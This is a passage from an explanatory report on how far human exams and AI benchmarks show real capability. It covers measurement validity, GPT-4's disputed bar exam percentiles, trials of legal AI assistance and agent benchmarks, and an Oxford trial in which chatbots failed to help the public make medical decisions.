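The factor is below 1 because people with very high scores have usually been a little lucky. For a person who scores 90, the formula predicts a skill of 72.8, and about 95% of people with that score will have a skill within 10 points of the prediction.

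Now suppose a model takes the exam. Its memory for legal text adds 30 extra points to its score but doesn't improve its practical work, so its score is 40 + skill + luck. If its skill is 50, well below the human average, it will typically score 90. An employer who uses the formula for humans will overestimate its skill by almost 23 points.

| Test-taker | Actual skill | Typical score | Skill predicted by the human formula |
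|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Weak person | 50 | 60 | 53.6 |
| Strong person | 80 | 90 | 72.8 |
| Model with a 30-point memory bonus | 50 | 90 | 72.8 |
| Model with a 20-point format penalty | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A person with a skill of 50 has about 3 chances in 10 million of scoring 90 or more, while the model has an even chance. This grossly violates measurement invariance, even though the exam works well for people. The last row shows the opposite error. If an awkward answer format lowers a very capable model's score by 20 points, the human formula rates it as average.

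If all models receive the same 30-point bonus, the exam still ranks them correctly against one another, apart from luck. But the bonus invalidates comparisons with people, including any human percentile like those OpenAI published for GPT-4.

The bonus may also differ between models, because developers train them on different material. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training on law would therefore raise a model's average score more than extra training on chemistry, but it would be absurd to say the law training had made the model more generally intelligent.

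### Checking the questions one by one

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they usually check whether an exam measures the same thing in two groups by comparing the groups' answers to individual questions. If a question is much harder for one group, even after allowing for the groups' overall difference in performance, it probably works differently for them. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

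*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the method to language models taking the same benchmarks in different languages. The researchers put each language on the same scale as English using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least in translation. They could then check whether any particular question had become unexpectedly easier or harder. The same procedure could compare models with people if enough people answered the same questions.

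If memorization helped a model equally on every question, comparing its answers could not distinguish that help from greater ability. The comparison can therefore expose a bad exam, but researchers need evidence from outside the test to prove that an exam measures the right thing.

Some evidence comes from attempts to test new exam questions on language models instead of students. Earlier studies summarized in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that models can preserve much of the human ordering of questions from easy to hard, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests. Models are less reliable at estimating how hard the questions are. In one case, the typical error was 1.9 on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. Ten models also systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a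 national exam in Brazil.

Models could find all the questions easier than people do even if the exam measured the same thing in both, since any more able group would. The differences in how the questions rank by difficulty are stronger evidence of a difference in what is measured, because they suggest that some questions are hard for people and models for different reasons. But the rankings partly agree, which is evidence against exams measuring something wholly unrelated in the two.

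Personality tests more clearly fail to measure in a model what they measure in a person. These questionnaires often pair statements such as "I am talkative" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers "agree" to everything gets 4 out of 5 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages on one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have an ordinary human personality. Sühr and colleagues report that models tuned to follow instructions show this pattern. Agreeing with everything earns no marks on a bar exam, so the result is stronger evidence about personality tests than about professional exams.

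### Tests designed for machines

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific tests instead. But a benchmark written for machines can also lack construct validity.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can stand for language understanding or vision as a whole. They compared benchmarks of general ability to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title. The museum, which Grover visits, claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms contain an odd assortment of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

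One of their main examples was GLUE, a set of tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. All the tasks involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. The creators did not start with a theory of language understanding and choose tasks to cover it. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

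A benchmark can be useful even though it is finite. Every exam for people is finite too, and a few hundred well-chosen questions can show a lot about how someone would do on the thousands left out. GLUE's problem was that nobody had defined the larger set of tasks it was supposed to represent. Cronbach and Meehl required such a definition for content validity. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks to test specific tasks in a known context, and other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors, to explore its broader abilities. They left open whether systems that succeed on one set of tasks tend to succeed on others, a question researchers have since studied with factor analyses of model scores.

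Criticism of this kind has become common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and lists construct validity among the recurring problems. The review deliberately gathered critical work, starting with Raji and colleagues' paper, so it shows what critics object to but not how many benchmarks are bad.

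Bean and colleagues examined the benchmarks themselves, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out all but 522. A team of 29 specialists then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

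| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Took questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
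| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions they found were contested, which leaves only about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition of what they measure.

These figures describe what the papers reported. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, and inclusion in the 53.4% doesn't establish validity, because that figure includes papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also took a good deal of judgment, and agreement between two specialists coding the same paper was only moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out test results that companies publish on their own, such as OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4.

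Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the errors, and justify the claim to construct validity. Several of these would help detect the memory bonus or format penalty in the example above. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its creators can test separately whether models can produce that format. They can also ask the same question in several wordings, which human exams rarely do because rewording seldom confuses people. If most of a model's errors are unrelated to the target ability, the score is measuring something else.

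Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of general logical reasoning. This illustrates Messick's point, because both conclusions are drawn from the same dataset.

### Objections to the argument

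Narayanan and Kapoor moved too quickly from the premise that models solve problems differently from people to the conclusion that exam results reveal little about how models will do at work. Cronbach and Meehl noted that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in completely different ways. They can do so because a well-tested theory connects both measurements to the same quantity. Similarly, a person and a model might use different methods to write a sound contract, and the client would have little reason to care which method was used.

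An exam can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an employer who has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks but finds that a block test predicts something useful. Bar exam scores could likewise predict the quality of models' legal work. However, the employer learned this by observing workers, and a correlation found among lawyers may not hold among models.

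Rankings may be more robust than the scores behind them. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which other scientists rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a good reason to use benchmarks for comparing models, but add that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A comparison between a model and a law graduate falls far short of that condition.

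Their best-known analogy compares giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse to measure. This fits personality tests well, because a model may have nothing that corresponds to extraversion. It is less convincing for professional skill, because a lawyer can judge whether a model has drafted a usable contract by reading it.

The exams are also imperfect measures of people. Kendra Albert, a lawyer who taught at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, called the bar exam "a terrible measure of people's ability to practice law" in *Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 recorded shortly before GPT-4's release. Albert, who had failed the California bar on the first attempt, said the exam largely tests memory of settled general principles, since its multistate part can't cover points on which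 the states differ. Albert found it entirely believable that GPT-4 could pass. Bender, who co-hosts the podcast, concluded that the exam has poor construct validity for people too.

If the bar exam is a weak measure of lawyers, it is unlikely to be a good measure of machines, which strengthens the critics' case against the GPT-4 headlines. But this also weakens their contrast between people and machines, because a bar score alone would not justify much confidence in a human candidate either. No More Marking suggests testing AI as employers test new staff, with a trial period on the job.

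No More Marking goes too far, though, in saying that we can learn nothing useful from exam results until we know how models achieve them. Employers rarely know how a candidate's brain produces an answer, but they can still learn whether high scorers do good work. A lack of validity evidence also doesn't show that a model is incompetent.

The invented example shows that a possible memory bonus weakens high scores as evidence much more than low ones. For a person, a score of 90 is about 270,000 times more likely with a skill of 80 than with a skill of 50. If a model is equally likely to have or lack the 30-point memory bonus, a skill of 50 with the bonus explains a score of 90 as well as a skill of 80 without it, so the score no longer favors either skill. A score of 60 would still be strong evidence against a skill of 80, provided that the format had not held the model back.

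Researchers could measure the bonus by giving a range of models both the exam and a set of practical tasks, and having lawyers grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. They could then fit a separate formula for models. There are more elaborate frameworks for building a validity case, but even this comparison would replace the most doubtful assumption with data.

Such a study would be harder to do with models than with people, because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were derived from a few originals, so the list contains far fewer than 4,500 independent cases. Models also change quickly, and a formula fitted to one generation may not hold for the next.

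## Does passing the bar exam show that a model can do legal work?

GPT-4's bar exam score is among the most scrutinized AI exam results. The researchers who ran the test published their method, a critic recalculated the result, and later experiments measured how AI affects the speed and quality of work on legal assignments. GPT-4 very probably passed, but it did not outscore 90% of the people readers would assume it was compared with, and it did little to improve the quality of law students' work.

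### How GPT-4 scored 297

The 400 points on the Uniform Bar Examination come from 200 multiple-choice questions (200 points), six half-hour essays (120) and two 90-minute performance tasks (80). For a performance task, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal sources, and draft a document that a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo. They must apply the law in the library even where it contradicts real law.

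*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) used official multiple-choice questions from past exams, which candidates can buy as a full-length practice test. For the written half, it used the July 2022 essay questions and performance tasks from state bar websites, so the July 2022 date in press reports applies only to that half.

Contamination is a weak objection to GPT-4's results on either half of the bar exam. The multiple-choice questions may have been written before GPT-4's training data ended, but they were behind a paywall. Although the written questions were free online, they appeared after the cutoff for most of that data. OpenAI also searched for copied questions and found no matches.

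GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for human test-takers. That result converted to 157 points out of 200. Its accuracy ranged from 88% in contracts to 61% in civil procedure, which is also the hardest subject for people.

Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers on a six-point scale. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tasks. Katz and colleagues had expected the performance tasks to be harder for it, because it would have to set aside what it knew about real law. The total was

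157 + (4.2/6 × 120) + (4.2/6 × 80) = 157 + 84 + 56 = 297.

OpenAI's figure of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice.

The published numbers fit this simple proportion, but states actually rescale written grades to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. The difference probably matters little near the pass mark, because the proportion converts a grade of 4, which most states treat as passing, to 133 out of 200, close to half of the usual pass mark of 270.

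The format of the test also gave GPT-4 some help. Katz and colleagues gave it the parts of each written question one at a time because this produced more detailed answers, while human candidates get the whole question at once.

### Doubts about the essay grades

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez repeated Katz and colleagues' multiple-choice test and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6%, but he questioned how they graded the essays. Official graders receive training, follow a detailed guide for each question, and practice on 30 essays until they agree on what each grade means. Katz and colleagues reported no such guide or training. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates in Maryland, whose grades are unknown, and they knew which answers came from GPT-4.

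Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process, but replied that they had debated each grade and leaned toward strictness. Outside reviewers, they said, had judged samples of the answers no less favorably than they had. They thought any error was unlikely to be large enough to change the result.

The claim that GPT-4 passed is right. It scored 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, an average grade of about 3.4. Martínez agrees that it would have failed only if the grades were wildly wrong. A modest grading error would still affect comparisons with people. He estimates that scoring nine points lower on the written half would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates on that half to the 24th.

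### One score, several percentiles

OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test-takers but cited no source for the distribution of bar exam scores, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish. An early draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile chart in a footnote, and Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the comparison group as people who took the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

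February test-takers are a poor comparison group for GPT-4 because many people who fail the main exam in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers took the exam. Repeat candidates score much lower, so the median Illinois score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile on the July chart.

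The July group also includes some repeat candidates, so Martínez estimated a distribution for first-timers alone. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the average first-timer's multiple-choice score, and chose its spread to match the share of first-timers who pass in New York. On this curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below 298, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

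To compare GPT-4 with people who qualified as lawyers, we have to remove everyone who scored below 270. The share of the remaining people whom GPT-4 beat is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but in his tables that figure belongs to a score of 300.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
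| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile in the bottom row is probably somewhat too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but people can pass with a lower written score if they do well enough on multiple choice. He concedes that it is implausible to assume everyone who passed scored at least 135 on the written half.

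Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason justifies using February results. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, also before the pandemic, and it gives a percentile about 20 points lower.

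GPT-4's percentile also depends on the prompt. When Martínez only asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With more careful instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for that half of the exam.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A state licensing board needs only the pass mark. Someone who says that GPT-4 outperforms lawyers should compare it with people who passed, among whom it scored slightly below the middle. Even that comparison may overstate the model's ability. Martínez, quoted in Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, pointed out that candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. He compared them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and don't train to run it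 faster. Experienced lawyers might well score lower than new graduates if they retook the exam without studying, but that wouldn't show they had become worse lawyers.

### Newer models and the redesigned exam

The dispute over percentiles matters much less for current models, at least on multiple choice. In March 2026, Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* reported that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 bar exam questions correctly, far above the human average. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, so it had no obvious reason to make these models look good.

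Results on written exams are more mixed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models averaged 13.1 out of 30 on essays from the Thai bar exam, and 42 students averaged 12.0. The two best models scored 20, one point below the best student, but five of the eight scored no higher than the median student. The models lost most of their marks on a partnership question that required them to separate the partners' duties to one another from their liability to outsiders.

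*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) shows a similar contrast between exam formats in India. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the historical top scorers on four objective law exams. On written papers, five graders gave it an average of 68 for practice and procedure, compared with 82 for human answers, and 62 for leading cases, compared with 74. Model and human scores were almost the same on advocacy and ethics.

The American exam is changing too. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (2026) reported that 10 jurisdictions gave its new NextGen exam in July 2026, while 44 still gave the old one. The rest of the rollout will take about two years. The new exam is meant to test skills such as legal research, advising clients and negotiation, as well as knowledge of the law. It keeps multiple-choice questions and performance tasks, and adds sets of questions that are each based on a single scenario.

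NextGen partly addresses the complaint that the bar exam rewards memory. A good score on it should be better evidence of practical skill than one on the old exam, for people and perhaps for models. But candidates still work from scenarios that examiners have written and trimmed to fit the available time. A question about advising a client supplies the client's story in a few paragraphs, whereas a practicing lawyer has to get the story from the client and notice what is missing.

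### Legal tasks that are hard to grade

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan argued in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) that the most consequential legal tasks are also the hardest to evaluate. They divided legal uses of AI into three kinds.

| Use | Example | How easy is it to evaluate? |
|---|---|---|
| Processing information | Sorting requests for advice by area of law | Usually easy, because lawyers agree on the answer |
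| Creativity, reasoning or judgment | Preparing a court filing | Hard, because good lawyers choose different strategies |
| Predicting the future | Estimating whether a defendant will reoffend | Hard, because relevant facts may be unavailable |

An AI system that prepared good court filings would change the legal profession far more than one that sorted requests perfectly. If researchers test mainly what is easy to grade, they will have the least evidence about the uses people care about most, which leaves room for exaggeration. Kapoor and colleagues recommended involving lawyers in designing tests.

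The argument explains why early evidence was poor, but a task without a single correct answer can still have better and worse answers. Law professors grade such answers when they mark essays. Since 2024, researchers have asked lawyers to list what any acceptable answer must contain and to compare anonymous pieces of work.

### Law students working with AI

Uplift studies compare people who work with an AI system to people who work without it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first randomized uplift study of legal analysis. They randomly assigned law students to complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

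This study tests the headlines of 2023 fairly directly, because it used the model that had passed the bar exam. Anyone who took the score to mean that GPT-4 wrote like an above-average lawyer would have expected it to improve students' work more than it did. The test is imperfect, since some students may have ignored good suggestions or accepted bad ones.

Newer systems did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which compared students who used no AI with students who used either OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, or Vincent AI, a product that looks up legal sources. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the study included 127 students from two law schools, and both systems substantially improved quality on four of six assignments. Productivity rose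 on five of the six, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The gains were especially large on complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (false statements or invented sources that a model presents as real).

Two law firms and the two universities paid for the study. OpenAI and Vincent's owner provided free access but no money.

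A trial published in April 2026 asked whether students who rely on AI learn less. Nick Bednar, Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 students an unfamiliar legal topic, restrictions that stay attached to personal property after a sale. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes its four stages:

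1. Students summarized a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI.
2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions from memory.
3. Both applied the rule to a new set of facts, with their own summaries but without AI.
4. Both had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

The students who started with AI wrote better summaries in less time. They understood the law no worse afterward, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They also wrote better memos in the third stage, which may be partly because they had better summaries to consult. In the last stage, revising with AI made many memos slightly worse and tended to bring strong work down toward the average.

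So the same model helped at one stage and did some harm at another. Its exam score would have been identical in both.

All three trials tested law students on simulated assignments, so they don't show how much experienced lawyers would gain. They also measured what a student and a model produced together. A model that improves a student's memo might still write a poor one by itself, and some models might do better without the student.

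Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a test that compared AI directly with lawyers. The evaluation company Vals AI gave four commercial products and a control group of lawyers seven kinds of tasks based on the work of large US firms, such as extracting information from documents. The products often did as well as the lawyers or better, and they were much faster.

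### AI agents on realistic assignments

Legal research has been a weak point for AI since lawyers began citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which commercial legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models hallucinated far more often.

Their own study, also from Vals AI, tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, inventing new facts for each one so that models could not rely on memory. The models worked as agents, meaning they could decide when to search the web, look up court decisions and read documents. They had up to three hours per question.

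The attorneys also wrote a checklist for each question, averaging about nine items that a correct answer must include. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every item and all its citations were valid.

| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without research tools | Partial credit without research tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 63.0% |
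| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 42.6% |

The gap between the first two columns shows how much the scoring rule matters. On the bar exam, 270 of 400 points is enough to pass, and a candidate can make up for a weak essay elsewhere. By that standard, 85% would be an excellent result. But a client who loses a case because a memo overlooked an exception gets no benefit from the rest of the memo. The omissions were often serious, and across all the models, about 30% of answers missed at least one item that the attorneys had weighted most heavily.

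Some of the gap is arithmetic. If a model had an 85.4% chance of meeting each of nine or ten items independently, it would meet them all only about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 met them all more often than that, which suggests its omissions were concentrated in certain questions. The models had particular trouble reconciling conflicting authorities. Their average success rate ranged from 44% in health law to 15% in family law.

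Another model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. Drozdov and colleagues first compared it with three attorneys on 341 checklist items. It agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the items, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%. The grading therefore seems about as reliable as a lawyer's. However, the study compares the models with the attorneys' written standard, not with attorneys who answered the same questions with the same time and tools. Some lawyers would miss items too, so we can't tell from a 43% success rate whether the model is better or worse than a typical lawyer.

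The last two columns come closest to the conditions of a bar exam, where candidates can't look anything up. Every model did much worse without its tools, and the strongest models' scores fell the most. Part of the drop may come from having to cite sources from memory, but partial credit fell as well. A closed-book exam therefore leaves out much of what makes current models useful for research.

Harvey, a legal AI company, has published a benchmark with longer assignments. According to *Parthenon Law* (2026), it contains 1,251 matters in 24 practice areas, with a median of seven source files and 57 grading criteria per matter. Researchers at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, tested their own model and several others on it. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* scores of 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 80.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.1% for GPT-5.4.

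These percentages are almost certainly shares of criteria met, not of matters completed. If a model's omissions were independent, it would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to complete 86.9% of matters with 57 criteria each. A model that met 99% of the criteria would complete only 56% of the matters.

The same researchers also tested the models on LegalBench, a well-known set of shorter legal reasoning tasks. Models that scored higher on it did not tend to score higher on the long assignments in Harvey's benchmark. Across ten large models, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Among five smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best score on LegalBench, 83.1%, and by far the worst on Harvey's benchmark, 34.2%.

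The large models all score between 77% and 84% on LegalBench, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. Several of the models also have a common origin. A low score on the long assignments may reflect trouble with handling files more than ignorance of the law, but a law firm would still have to deal with that trouble.

*Recursa* (2026) describes another benchmark from Harvey, which simulates an entire law firm with 46 fictional clients and 9,288 files. To do well, an agent has to learn the firm's practices and work out whether the documents it finds are complete and current. No licensing exam can test this, because each firm's practices are different.

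### Which of the 2023 criticisms still apply?

The objection that exams measure the wrong thing has held up best. It was mostly an argument from first principles when Narayanan and Kapoor made it in *AI Snake Oil*, but there is now evidence for it. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but improved students' work only slightly. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, most of the strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on requests for legal advice, where they had to work out what the person wanted and recommend practical steps.

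The conclusion that we can learn "very little" about professional work from exam results was too strong. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam, GPT-4 passed it, and the models of 2026 get about nine in ten multiple-choice questions right. Over roughly the same period, the measured benefit of AI for law students grew from small and unreliable to substantial. The trials used different tasks, and models also gained the ability to search and to reason at length, so we can't treat the whole increase as something the exam scores predicted. But a model that did as badly on the bar exam as GPT-3.5 would be unlikely to write a sound legal memo today, and a firm could reasonably use a low score to rule a model out.

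Contamination is a minor concern for the newer studies. Drozdov and colleagues keep all but five of their questions private, and the trials compared groups of students who did the same assignments.

Reliability got less attention in 2023 than it deserved. Suppose a research question takes a lawyer four hours. She can give it to a model that is fully correct 43% of the time, check the answer, and do the work herself if the answer is wrong. If her check catches every error and a wrong answer is worthless, she saves time on average only when checking takes less than 43% of four hours, or about an hour and 43 minutes. For a model that is fully correct 8.7% of the time, the limit is 21 minutes. In practice, she can often repair a flawed answer, so she can spend longer checking and still save time. But she may also miss an error, which could do far more harm than four hours of lost work. A lawyer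 can't tell from a bar exam score how often a model's answers will be fully correct or how long they will take to check.

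## Do high medical exam scores lead to better medical decisions?

A medical exam score is mainly evidence of what a model knows. Whether that knowledge leads to better decisions also depends on how well the model works from a real patient's record, and on what patients and doctors decide after consulting it. Models have outperformed doctors at diagnosing real patients from written records, but people have benefited less from using them. In a British trial, members of the public who consulted a model made no better choices than people who looked for information in their usual way. In several other trials, doctors working with a model did worse than the model alone.

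The models' medical knowledge itself varies across tests. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the models that beat human experts on US licensing questions trailed them on Indian entrance exams, and the best model's 3.6-point lead on PubMedQA was about the size of the margin of error.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues tested whether language models help the public make medical decisions (Bean, Payne et al., 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024, and each worked through up to two scenarios written as if the reader were the patient. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache during a night out at the cinema.

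Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from allergic rhinitis to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The choices were self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Because the scenarios were new, no model could have memorized them.

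The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Everyone chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

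| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

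Participants with a model were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. Both groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

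The models' own results show a gap between knowledge and judgment. Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right level of care less than half the time.

Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". But the trial compared models with search engines and similar sources, not with physicians. It found the models no better for choosing care and worse for working out what might be wrong. Participants don't seem to have noticed this, as those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

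### Where the right answer got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. At most 34.5% of users then named one in their final answer. Even if all of those users got it from the conversation, only about half of the users who saw a relevant condition named one. The rate fell by about 30 percentage points at each step.

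The first loss occurred largely because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second loss occurred because users struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. On average, a conversation mentioned 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, and users' final answers listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

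In two conversations that attracted a good deal of attention, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the reply to one of them, which suggested that the cause was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. GPT-4o told the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain.

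Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign for this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o was right to respond to that detail, although the university presented such cases as large changes in advice after slight variations in wording. GPT-4o's mistake in the first conversation was to offer reassurance without asking how the headache began.

Doctors ask such questions routinely, and much of diagnosis depends on the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. The writer of an exam question has already gathered this information and included the details that matter.

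The scoring may exaggerate the difference between models and users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed four or five conditions had an advantage over a person who listed one. The scoring rule can't easily explain why the control group beat the people with models, because it applied to both groups.

### What exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict

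To see whether a test that is easier to run would have revealed the problem, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same ten conditions. They compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for identifying relevant conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

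This gap matters more because the models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. A model's good score on gallstone questions, for example, gave little indication of how its users would do with the gallstones scenario.

This finding is limited because MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, and scores based on so few questions are noisy, which tends to hide a correlation. The comparison is also mostly between topics. The trial tested only three models, so it could not establish whether people do better with a higher-scoring model, but it does show that a high score is not enough to ensure good results.

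Some developers test medical chatbots on simulated patients, so the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

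Results with simulated patients only weakly predicted in which scenarios real people would choose care well, and did not predict which conditions people would identify. A language model probably describes symptoms more fully than a person who doesn't know which ones are important.

### Would newer models do better?

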